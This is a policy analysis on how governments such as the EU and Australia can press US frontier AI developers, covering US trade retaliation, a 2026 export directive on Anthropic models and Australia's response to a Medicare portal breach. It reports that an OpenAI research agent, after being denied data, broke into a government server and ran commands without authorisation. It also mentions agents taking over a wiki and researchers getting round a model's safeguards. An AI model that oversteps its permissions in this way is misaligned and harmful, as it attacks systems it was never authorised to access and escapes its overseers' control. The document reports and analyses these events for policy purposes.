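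The United States usually retaliates under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative investigate foreign practices it considers unfair and respond with tariffs or other restrictions. The first Trump administration used it against countries that taxed large digital companies. In February 2025 the White House extended its complaint to the EU's Digital Markets Act, which covers competition, and its Digital Services Act, according to the law firm Skadden's note *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025).

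A series of threats and sanctions followed:

- **August 2025.** Trump threatened countries that had digital taxes or rules with extra tariffs and limits on exports of American chips (DW's *Digital taxes put US-EU trade talks under pressure*).
- **September 2025.** The Commission fined Google $3.46bn over its advertising business. Trump said he was prepared to open a Section 301 case (JURIST's *EU fines Google $3.46B for antitrust violations* (2025)).
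- **December 2025.** The Commission fined X €120m. The Trade Representative then named European companies that had enjoyed free access to the American market, among them Mistral (Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*). A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the Digital Services Act, and the others worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation.
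- **July 2026.** The Commission fined Google €890m under the Digital Markets Act. Trump said the next day that the United States would "immediately initiate a 301 investigation" and that the EU should reverse its fines, as reported by Ingham (2026), in *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*.

The EU mostly carried on enforcing its rules. It reportedly delayed the September 2025 fine for a few days because its trade commissioner was worried about tariffs, then imposed it. The Commission condemned the visa bans, and a month later it opened its investigation into Grok. The AI Office's new powers took effect nine days after Trump's July threat, and the office sent its first formal questions on schedule that month.

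The Commission gave some ground on what it would discuss. In August 2025 its spokeswoman said that the EU's digital rules had never been part of the trade talks, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump squares off with Brussels over its digital rulebook*. By April 2026 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, had said that the two sides were discussing the Digital Markets Act "really for the first time ever" (ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026)).

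Canada gave way much faster. On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over its digital services tax, and two days later Canada dropped the tax, hours before the first payments were due. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, while the EU sends about a fifth. For officials in a smaller country, their own country's share is one of the first figures worth checking.

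Even for the EU, US tariffs could involve far more money than a fine on Anthropic. The EU exported about €530bn of goods to the United States in 2024, so each extra percentage point of tariff would add roughly €5.3bn a year in duties if trade stayed the same. That is about four times the largest fine Anthropic could face in 2027. American importers would pay the duties at first, but European exporters would lose sales or cut their prices.

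US tariffs can easily be mistaken for retaliation even when they are not formally about digital rules. The day before Trump's July threat, the United States announced tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on 60 trading partners, citing forced labour in supply chains. On 25 November it proposed a 15% rate on EU goods, after an eight-month investigation into "excess manufacturing capacity" (NewsIreland.EU's *US threatens EU with new tariffs* (2026)).

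A government is also likely to get months of warning, because Section 301 investigations take that long. The administration turned to Section 301 in early 2026, after the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs (Thompson Hine's *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigations*, 2026). The United States opened a case against Brazil in July 2025 and announced almost eleven months later that it had grounds to act (the Office of the US Trade Representative's *Notice of Determination in Brazil 301 Investigation*, 2026). That case combined digital trade with ethanol, deforestation and corruption, which suggests that the United States may add a country's AI rules to a case about an unrelated trade dispute.

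### Was the Digital Omnibus a concession?

The EU's clearest retreat on AI is the Digital Omnibus, the amendment that postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, after nine months of American complaints and shortly after the Financial Times reported that Brussels was "engaging" with the Trump administration on changes to the Act. The timing makes the Omnibus look like a concession.

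But the Commission had plenty of European reasons for a delay. The bodies writing the technical standards for high-risk systems were badly late, so companies would have had to comply without knowing what counted as compliance. Many member states had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. Mario Draghi, whose 2024 competitiveness report the Commission had adopted as its guide, later called for a delay too.

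The contents of the Omnibus also fit the European explanation better. Many of the companies that the delay helps are European. The rules for general-purpose models, which matter most to OpenAI and Anthropic, stayed in force, and the Commission gained its powers to enforce them on the planned date. The Omnibus even added the ban on "nudification" systems after a scandal over an American chatbot. Five days after the Commission published its proposal, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was in Brussels asking for further changes to digital rules in return for lower steel tariffs. He would hardly have needed to ask if the Omnibus had been what the EU gave in return for lower tariffs.

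American pressure may well have made the delay easier to pass, since it gave supporters another argument. The economist Cristina Caffarra made a similar charge about a different law. She said that the Commission had weakened the "buy European" rules in its June 2026 technology package under pressure from Washington, according to Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*.

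### The export directive of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior American officials about it (GMF's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*).

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5.21 pm Washington time on 12 June. The letter required it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger, and that the same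 standard would halt new releases by every frontier developer.

The danger seems to have been modest. Amazon's technique got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, which anyone can download. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test.

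The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two grounds: a power to control emerging technologies, and a rule against supplying military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department used them to restrict users in every country. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. An American customer with staff in Canada sued. A court could still reject this reading in a later case, but a foreign hospital or bank that had lost access to its model couldn't wait for the ruling.

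On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain trusted American organisations, including their foreign staff. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity to it. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls (The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026)). Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but refuses more harmless programming requests. It promised American testers wider access to models and safeguards before release, along with staff and computing to help them.

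Washington thus obtained a product safeguard and a commitment to outside testing with a single letter in under three weeks, while foreign governments got no such promises.

### How allies reacted

The ban alarmed allied governments. It had cut off security staff in partner countries who were using the models for defence (Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026)). Within a week, more than 100 American and allied security experts had signed an open letter asking for the ban to be lifted (GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*). The European Commission said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", and Virkkunen, the EU's tech chief, wrote that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026)).

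European politicians mostly concluded that Europe needed its own AI. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK. According to Nolan's report, the Commission's technology package, published nine days before the directive, aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The package would apply a strong European sovereignty standard to only about 10% of cloud contracts, and neither measure would have helped anyone on 12 June.

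Several commentators predicted that customers abroad would turn away from American models. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin". But *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, the Axios article that quotes him, also reports that 35 countries signed an American-led declaration on AI soon after the directive. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, about $16.9bn, was higher than its revenue for the whole first half of the year. That total doesn't separate foreign customers from American ones, so some foreign customers may have left, but there was no mass departure.

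The directive showed that Washington could cut off access within hours, though it wasn't retaliation, since no foreign government had asked Anthropic for anything. A foreign government that threatens to exclude a developer's product now has to consider that the United States might withdraw the product first, along with others that the foreign government wants to keep.

A second order could also be easier to sustain than the first. Americans lost Fable 5 in June because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. That gave the administration a domestic reason to settle quickly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* has since advised developers and their customers to consider checks on users' nationality. Once those checks exist, the government could cut off foreign users without cutting off Americans.

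### Developers that withhold their products

Companies often say that regulation forced them to keep a product out of Europe. An official can test this claim by comparing the EU with places that have different laws, or by comparing two products that the law treats differently.

| Product | What happened in Europe | Evidence about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in the EU in July 2023, two months after most of the world | Legal. Ireland's privacy regulator said Google had not yet given it a proper assessment |
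| Meta's image-reading Llama models | Meta's licence excluded EU users from September 2024 | Partly legal. Meta planned a release in the UK, whose privacy law is nearly the same, and blamed uncertainty about how EU regulators would act |
| Apple Intelligence | Reached EU iPhones in April 2025, about five months late | Largely legal. EU users could already run it on Macs, which the Digital Markets Act doesn't cover |
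| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Arrived in February 2025, about 11 weeks late | Unclear. The UK and Switzerland waited too, and OpenAI was short of computing at launch |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | Not offered outside the United States at launch in September 2026 | American policy, not European law |

The legal causes in this table are privacy and competition law. There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer keeping a model out of Europe because of the AI Act's safety duties, although those have applied since August 2025. In most of the cases in the table, the company also gave way within months, which suggests that staying out was worse for it than complying. Companies can also blame the law for a commercial delay. A company with too little computing power has to launch later in some places, and blaming a regulator is less embarrassing than admitting the shortage.

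The closest example of a host government backing such a company is Apple's dispute with Britain over encryption. Early in 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide a way into encrypted backups, reportedly for users anywhere in the world. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption from British customers rather than comply, and American officials took its side. In August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. According to the Financial Times, Britain then issued a new order covering only British users. The dispute was not about AI, and many security experts thought Apple was protecting its customers. But the case suggests that the US government objects most to demands that affect its own citizens, which is a problem for a foreign government that wants companies to change how they contain their agents worldwide.

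American officials can also tell companies not to comply with foreign rules. In August 2025 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, warned more than a dozen technology companies, including Google's parent and Microsoft, that they might break American law if they censored Americans or weakened their privacy to satisfy the EU or Britain. Testing a model for dangerous abilities doesn't censor Americans or weaken their privacy, but a demand to change a model's output for users everywhere could fall under that warning. Foreign governments should therefore keep safety demands separate from rules about speech.

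### Open-weight models as an alternative

A government that can't be sure of American models will look at open-weight ones, which have improved fast enough to matter. Raschka calculates that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind the best public closed models, while China's Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the gap in hacking was six to seven months ("Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber").

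Use of Chinese open-weight models has grown too. On OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to many different models, they went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. OpenRouter's users have chosen to shop around, so the figure is weak evidence about the much larger number of people who use one company's chatbot or have a contract with it. Graylin and Rosenwasser also note that Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have built national models on China's Qwen. The Chinese developer Z.ai released a model the day after the directive, but it must have trained the model well before then. The directive therefore affected at most the timing and advertising of the release, and Graylin and Rosenwasser go too far in treating the release as the market's response.

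A substitute also makes a threat of exclusion more believable. Suppose that local businesses gain $1bn a year from an American model. With no substitute, a year's ban would cost them all of it. If an open-weight model gave them three-quarters of the benefit and switching cost $50m, then:

Cost of a year's ban = $1bn − $750m + $50m = $300m

Three-quarters of the benefit may be about right for programming. "Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights" (The Rundown AI, December 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. But a team defending a power grid could lose far more than a quarter of the benefit if it is six months behind an attacker.

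If the government carried out the threat, its citizens would end up with models whose safeguards any user can remove, even though it had originally asked for better-tested and better-guarded models. It could require companies that host these models to run misuse filters, keep logs and report incidents, but it would have no control over someone running a copy at home. For safety, the alternative is therefore more useful as a bargaining position than as a policy to carry out.

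Chinese open-weight models are still clearly useful as a reserve, because a copy already on a ministry's own servers keeps working whatever Washington orders. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, doubts that such models can be a main source of frontier AI, because Chinese developers might stop releasing them once other countries depend on them. If that happened, the copies in reserve would age but remain usable.

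### Preparing for a response

Leicht, writing before the June directive, distinguishes three risks for a country that imports AI: a supplier may raise prices, it may ration computing power when supplies are short, or its government may order a complete cut-off. He recommends using several suppliers to guard against the first two. For a cut-off, he recommends a secure domestic system, with a weaker but friendly developer such as Mistral in reserve. He thought a cut-off would destroy the exporting country's credibility for a long time. The eighteen-day cut-off seems to have done less damage than that, so officials should consider a cut-off more likely than he did.

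The June events make it possible to check each precaution against a real case:

| Precaution | Would it have helped on 12 June 2026? |
|---|---|
| An older model from the same developer | Yes. Anthropic's other models stayed on |
| A second American developer | Yes, because the order named only Anthropic's models. A wider order would defeat it |
| A contract guaranteeing access | Not with access, because a contract can't override export law |
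| The American model running in a local data centre | No. The order covered foreign nationals everywhere |
| An open-weight model on domestic servers | Yes, with weaker abilities |

A second supplier helps only if agencies can successfully switch to it. A hospital or tax office should run its important tasks on the second supplier's model every few months, since instructions written for one model often fail on another. Officials should do this before they threaten to exclude a developer, because the developer will judge the threat partly by whether the government could manage without its model.

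Contracts are still worth having. Standard terms let a developer change its prices and models almost at will, so Leicht proposes national agreements that set conditions for private customers as well as for the government. These could oblige the developer to give immediate notice of any order affecting access, keep an older model running, apply for export licences on its customers' behalf, help them move their data and refund them for what they can't use. Only the American government can promise not to cut a country off. An ally could reasonably ask it for advance warning and an exemption for named hospitals, banks and cyber defenders, similar to the one Lutnick gave trusted American organisations on 26 June.

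The outside government's rules should treat all nationalities alike, in effect as well as in wording. Trump accused the EU of giving China's largest technology companies a "complete pass". Britain's digital services tax never mentions Americans, but it applies only to groups with more than £500m in worldwide digital revenue, and Ingham reports that it raised almost £360m from American groups in its first year. A threshold based on a model's capabilities, or on the computing used to build it, would also catch Chinese and European developers. The Commission was wise to send binding questions to Chinese firms as well as to OpenAI and Anthropic, and it could publish the number of recipients from each country. Equal treatment won't prevent a Section 301 case, since the law also covers practices that are merely "unreasonable", but it makes it harder to claim that the rules single out American companies.

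Timing is harder to control. If the Commission opens formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, they will come within weeks of the American proposal for a 15% tariff, and Washington could easily link the two. Waiting for a quiet month would probably mean waiting indefinitely, because the United States made threats in August, September and December 2025 and again in June and July 2026. It is better for a regulator to publish its timetable months ahead, so that a decision looks like a scheduled step rather than a move in a trade dispute.

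A foreign government can also time its demands to follow American ones. By February the companies in the White House Accord should have external auditors and minimum internal standards. If the government then asked for a copy of those standards and the auditors' terms of reference, it would be requesting something the companies had already promised the president, so the administration would find it hard to call the request an attack on American business.

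## Combining tools in a smaller market: Australia after the Medicare portal breach

Most governments have much less bargaining power than the EU. Australia produces about 1.5% of the world's output and has no frontier developer. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website. The government's response draws on most of the tools available to an outside government, though several are still only plans.

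### Before the breach

Until September 2026, Australia's plans for AI companies were mainly about electricity, water and copyright. In July the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced standards that would require large data centres to pay for their own new power supply and grid connections, cut their consumption when the grid needed it, and use water efficiently. No company was to train AI on Australian creative work without the artist's control. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton said they expected to legislate early in 2027. On 15 July the government set up an Office of AI in the prime minister's department (PM&C) to design the standards. The office's other job, according to PM&C's web page *Office of AI*, is to "unlock AI training in Australia", which will be hard to reconcile with the promise to artists.

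Frontier safety fell mainly to the new Australian AI Safety Institute, which tests models but has no power over the companies that make them. In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech given before the breach became public, Charlton said the institute had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. He preferred to leave regulation to existing bodies, such as the medicines and online safety regulators, and wanted to deal with misbehaving AI "while it's still confined to the testing lab". The agent entered the Medicare portal during OpenAI's internal training and evaluation.

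Meanwhile a non-profit called Good Ancestors was promoting a plan to ministers' offices for a permit to train AI models in Australia. A company would pay a fee, let Australian artists and publishers opt out, and meet the government's energy and water conditions. In return, it would have legal certainty that copyright law didn't restrict its training. In an email of 1 June, which the industry department, DISR, later released, someone apparently from the group wrote that the plan would charge AI companies for "what they value most, access to the Australian market". The group's outline also allowed for "other national-interest conditions", which could include safety testing.

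Australia was therefore mainly offering developers permission to train models there. Developers already sell to Australians without a permit. To use its consumer market as leverage, a government has to be willing to restrict such sales, which would be much less popular than charging for a permit that nobody has yet.

### The breach

The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it failed to get non-public data from a government health institute and turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients'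 records.

Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament in November, show how slowly the news travelled. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates:

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hasn't recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI has recorded it but hasn't told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
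| The news reaches the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

A rule requiring a report within 72 hours of the company finding out would have saved about 26 of these 92 days. The longest delay came before OpenAI found the breach, so a reporting deadline wouldn't have shortened it. OpenAI found the breach only when it went back through billions of agent runs. To learn of the next breach sooner, Australia needs developers to monitor agents while they run, or at least to check the logs within days.

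The government also lost time. At 2.42 am, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email in a "daily sweep" almost 36 hours later, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said that his colleagues had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. A named contact who answers at all hours would remove that excuse next time and would cost very little.

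Albanese announced the breach while in New York for the UN General Assembly. White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* calls it the first publicly disclosed case of an AI agent getting into a government website without human instruction. Albanese complained directly to Sam Altman that the breach was "completely unacceptable", although he described its direct effects as minor.

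### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI apologised on 29 September and said it would set up an Australian task force to prevent further attacks (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both declined to attend a Senate hearing planned for 1 October, citing short notice, but appeared before a joint parliamentary committee five days later. Altman did not attend (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Kwon repeated OpenAI's apology and said the company would report data security incidents immediately and was introducing an "immediate intervention" system for agents found capable of unauthorised actions (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

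The task force is the change most clearly due to Australia, because OpenAI created it for Australia. The promise of immediate reporting is harder to attribute to Albanese's complaint. OpenAI had already promised a worldwide disclosure framework on 5 September, the day after researchers exposed its agents' takeover of the German wiki. It emailed Services Australia five days later, when it had known about the Medicare breach for at least four weeks. The publicity about the wiki may well have prompted that email.

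If the intervention system works, it is the most important of the three changes, because it affects how OpenAI runs agents inside the company. No public evidence shows how it works or whether anyone outside OpenAI has tested it. OpenAI had plenty of other reasons to build it, including the attack on Hugging Face and the European Commission's questions.

OpenAI kept looking for more breaches. It has since notified Australia about a sixth government site (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026). Anthropic told the committee that it had reviewed its transcripts and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. Nobody outside Anthropic is known to have checked this, but the company has now made the claim to a parliament and would be embarrassed if a later incident contradicted it.

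### What the government still only plans

In September the government commissioned a rapid review from its own agencies. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* criticises the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure but says the company has been constructive since then. It also criticises the government's procedures, which were designed for malicious hackers and didn't help agencies recognise a new kind of incident. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations. These include considering the "failure to prevent" offence and compulsory reporting, within a fixed time, of AI agents' break-ins and other misaligned behaviour.

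On the same day, Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator and six duties for frontier developers. The duties would apply to every frontier company operating in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The regulator could impose "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments.

None of this is in force. The government intends to put the duties into the AI standards bill it was already preparing for 2027, so it won't have to find parliamentary time for a separate one. But that bill also covers data centres' electricity and artists' copyright, and a fight over either could delay the safety duties. Anthropic's representative told the October inquiry that getting copyright agreements for everything used in training would be "technically impossible". If the copyright dispute drags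 on, ministers should move the safety duties into their own bill. They should also refuse to weaken either the safety duties or artists' protections in exchange for strengthening the other.

### Which tool to use first

Australia sensibly began with a public complaint, a parliamentary inquiry and a review, and left legislation for later. Blocking ChatGPT would have inconvenienced millions of Australians without affecting an agent that OpenAI ran internally. Prosecutors would have had to prove intent. The prime minister's complaint took days and cost almost nothing, and companies that had turned down one hearing attended another within a week.

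The weak point is that months will pass between the November announcement and the first enforceable duty. A bill that parliament debates in early 2027 may not take effect until later that year. In the meantime, the government could sign a short written agreement with each developer. The developer would promise to report any unauthorised entry into an Australian system to a named official within 72 hours, and to let the AI Safety Institute check its controls on agents. OpenAI says it now reports incidents immediately, so it would be odd for it to refuse to put that in writing. The agreement would also give the government a record of the company's practices before the law takes effect.

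Keeping OpenAI cooperative in the meantime shouldn't be too hard. It has said it will work with the government on the legislation, and reviewers recommended that officials work with its task force and explore exchanging staff. Both sides would learn from an exchange, but a small institute could become reluctant to criticise a company that employs its former staff and lends it new ones. Seconded staff should not work on assessments of their own employer. The law could also borrow the EU Code's clause that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

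Under the government's plan, the same institute has to keep developers' trust as a research partner and gather evidence that a regulator might use to fine them. A developer may show testers less if it expects their findings to lead to fines. The law could reduce this problem by having the institute report a flaw to the regulator only if it is dangerous or the developer hasn't fixed it within a set time.

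### What to copy from the EU

The table compares the six duties listed in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) with the most similar EU rules.

| Planned Australian duty | Nearest EU rule | What Australia could do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep security controls at every stage of development and use | Security against named attackers | Require live monitoring of any agent with internet access, including in tests |
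| Identify and reduce major risks | Risk assessment for each model | Ask for the EU's Model Report on the day the EU gets it |
| Report cybersecurity incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Set 72 hours for any unauthorised entry, harmful or not |
| Allow independent assessment | Outside evaluators, with at least 20 working days recommended | Ask for the same period, and a written answer to each serious finding |
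| Publish a safety framework | Public summary | Accept the European or Californian one |
| Keep up with changing standards | Regular updates to the framework | Let the regulator update technical rules after consultation |

Copying the EU's definition of a serious incident would be a mistake, because it would miss breaches like the one in the Medicare portal, where the agent harmed no one and disrupted nothing critical. Australia has said its security duty will cover development. The reporting duty also needs to cover development explicitly, to avoid the kind of doubt that surrounds the EU's research exemption.

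The regulator will also need people who can judge what it receives. Information Age reported that the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked of the November plan, "Where are those people in the plan?" The institute has already hired people from its British counterpart and Google DeepMind. If Australia relied on the EU's documents and Britain's testing methods, its staff could concentrate on questions that nobody else will ask, such as whether agents have been inside Australian systems.

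### Does Australia need to host AI training?

The rapid review recommends encouraging developers to do research, training and safety work in Australia, "to maximise leverage" over them. Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, goes further. According to So, Arabia thinks the regulator will be effective only if Australia joins the frontier AI supply chain, and she names copyright licensing as the first barrier to attracting the computing needed for training.

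Arabia's claim is too strong. The European Commission got answers from OpenAI and Anthropic because they sell in Europe, while Britain has hosted Google DeepMind for years and is not known to have changed the company's safety practices by doing so. Hosting also takes years to arrange. It might help later if Australia puts safety terms into its training permits from the start, but the six duties don't require any chips to be in the country.

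### How much Australia could demand alone

Suppose that Australia provides 2% of Anthropic's revenue, slightly more than its share of world output. On the figures used earlier ($35bn of yearly revenue and a margin of 43%), Anthropic would earn about $300m a year in profit there. Suppose also that parliament sets the maximum fine at $300m, and that the company estimates a 10% chance of a fine and a 2% chance of being excluded for a year, as before.

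Expected cost of defiance = (10% × $300m) + (2% × $300m) = $36m a year

That is enough to obtain incident reports, documents and regular access for testers, which is most of what the November plan asks for. But it is far too little to force an expensive change to how a developer runs its agents worldwide. According to a headline on Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says reviewing its agents' activity costs more than $500,000 a day, which would be about $180m over a year. If that is right, OpenAI was already spending far more on the problem than a market of Australia's size could have forced it to.

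Copying the EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide revenue would help Australia less than it seems. For Anthropic, that would be about $1.5bn in 2027, or five years of profit from Australia. The company might leave the country rather than pay, and a Californian court wouldn't enforce the fine. A smaller maximum based on Australian revenue, combined with a power to suspend a single product or function, would be a more credible threat.

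Australia is also less exposed to American tariffs than Canada, because only about a twentieth of its goods exports go to the United States. But it depends heavily on the United States for defence, including for the nuclear-powered submarines it plans to buy. In September, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) was already linking the breach to concerns about technology relations between the two countries.

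### Bargaining with other countries

Several people, including Anton Leicht, have proposed that middle powers bargain together, and Charlton's speech called for them to cooperate on AI safety. The case for bargaining together is strongest when governments demand a worldwide change, because the developer pays for such a change only once, however many governments ask for it. Suppose properly containing its agents would cost a developer $500m a year. The table shows how likely exclusion would have to look before the developer gave in, leaving out fines. The British and Canadian shares of revenue are guesses, like Australia's.

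| Countries making the demand | Share of revenue | Yearly profit at stake | Chance of exclusion needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 2% | $0.3bn | Even certainty isn't enough |
| Australia and Canada | 4% | $0.6bn | 83% |
| Australia, Canada and the UK | 8% | $1.2bn | 42% |
| All three and the EU | 23% | $3.5bn | 14% |

Pooling markets raises leverage, and a coalition that includes the EU could win concessions that Australia could never win alone. Pooling works much less well if each government requires its own tests and forms, because the developer's costs then rise with the number of members.

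The table also shows how much a coalition loses when one member leaves. If Britain left the group of three, exclusion would have to look twice as likely for the threat to work, so a developer would have a strong reason to draw Britain away. It could offer early access to its next model. British ministers would immediately get something they value, and Britain would still benefit if Australia and Canada won the safer agents without it. Every member has the same reason to let the others make the threat.

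Recent events suggest that governments take such offers. Britain regained pre-release testing in October through its own talks with Washington. The United Arab Emirates negotiated alone for American chips and got them. The White House can also offer or withdraw privileges, as it did when it asked developers to keep new models from Britain's institute. A coalition would therefore have to stay united against the United States as well as the companies.

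Australia may be a little less willing to give up a joint demand in exchange for early access to frontier models. Its Department of Home Affairs told agencies that they didn't need the most advanced models to stay protected and should fix basic security first, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. But that advice is about protecting government systems, and Australian businesses and researchers may see early access differently.

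Australia has also seen what happens when countries act one at a time. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week over a law that would make it pay publishers. The government amended the law, and the company signed deals with publishers. When Canada passed a similar law in 2023, Facebook's owner, Meta, blocked news there rather than pay, and the next year it said it wouldn't renew its Australian deals. Meta became less willing to pay after a second country made the same demand, perhaps because it expected more countries to follow. If the two laws had taken effect together, Meta would have had to block news in both countries at once to avoid paying, though it might still have done so.

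This partly supports the worry of Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, about legislating alone. But it is a reason for Britain to legislate alongside Australia, which already plans to, rather than wait.

#### What a coalition could agree on

Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009 after the financial crisis and which Mark Carney, now Canada's prime minister, used to chair. The financial board's decisions aren't legally binding. National regulators agree on standards there, put them into their own laws and review each other's progress. The board also publishes a list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage, and national regulators hold those banks to stricter rules.

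A technology board built the same way could list the developers that need the closest supervision and agree on one incident form and one standard for tests. This would make the members' demands more alike, though it would not give Australia the power to threaten anyone. It would be hard to decide whether to include the United States, which sits on the financial board. As a member, it could weaken the technology board's standards, but without it the board would lack the only government that can regulate most frontier developers at home.

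Existing cooperation requires little of its members. Australia joined more than 20 countries in calling for AI to stay under human direction and control, which the United States and China haven't signed up to, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*. The safety institutes' agreements of May 2026 are more practical, since Britain and Canada share risk intelligence and testing methods with Australia, but neither agreement is known to guarantee access to a model.

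Those agreements could also include a clause against side deals. If a developer gave one member's institute early access to a model, it would have to offer the other members the same access on the same security terms. This would make it harder for developers to use privileged access to win one government's favor. But a developer might respond by offering early access to nobody, and Britain, which has the most access to lose, would be the hardest member to persuade. It might accept a weaker version in which its institute shares findings quickly and the others help with the testing.

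The members would also do better to write automatic steps into their laws than to rely on joint threats. For example, each law could require the country's regulator to open a review within 30 days of another member's regulator restricting a product. A developer could still lobby each government, but it would have to persuade ministers to break their own law, which is harder than persuading them not to make a threat.

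An easier start would be for several governments to ask AI developers the same question on the same day. OpenAI has already searched billions of agent runs and told Australia which of its government sites the agents got into. Canada, Britain and any other government could ask OpenAI for a similar list of their own systems. They could also ask Anthropic, which has already searched its transcripts for Australia. Repeating the search would take each company little work, and a government that got no answer would know which company to investigate first.
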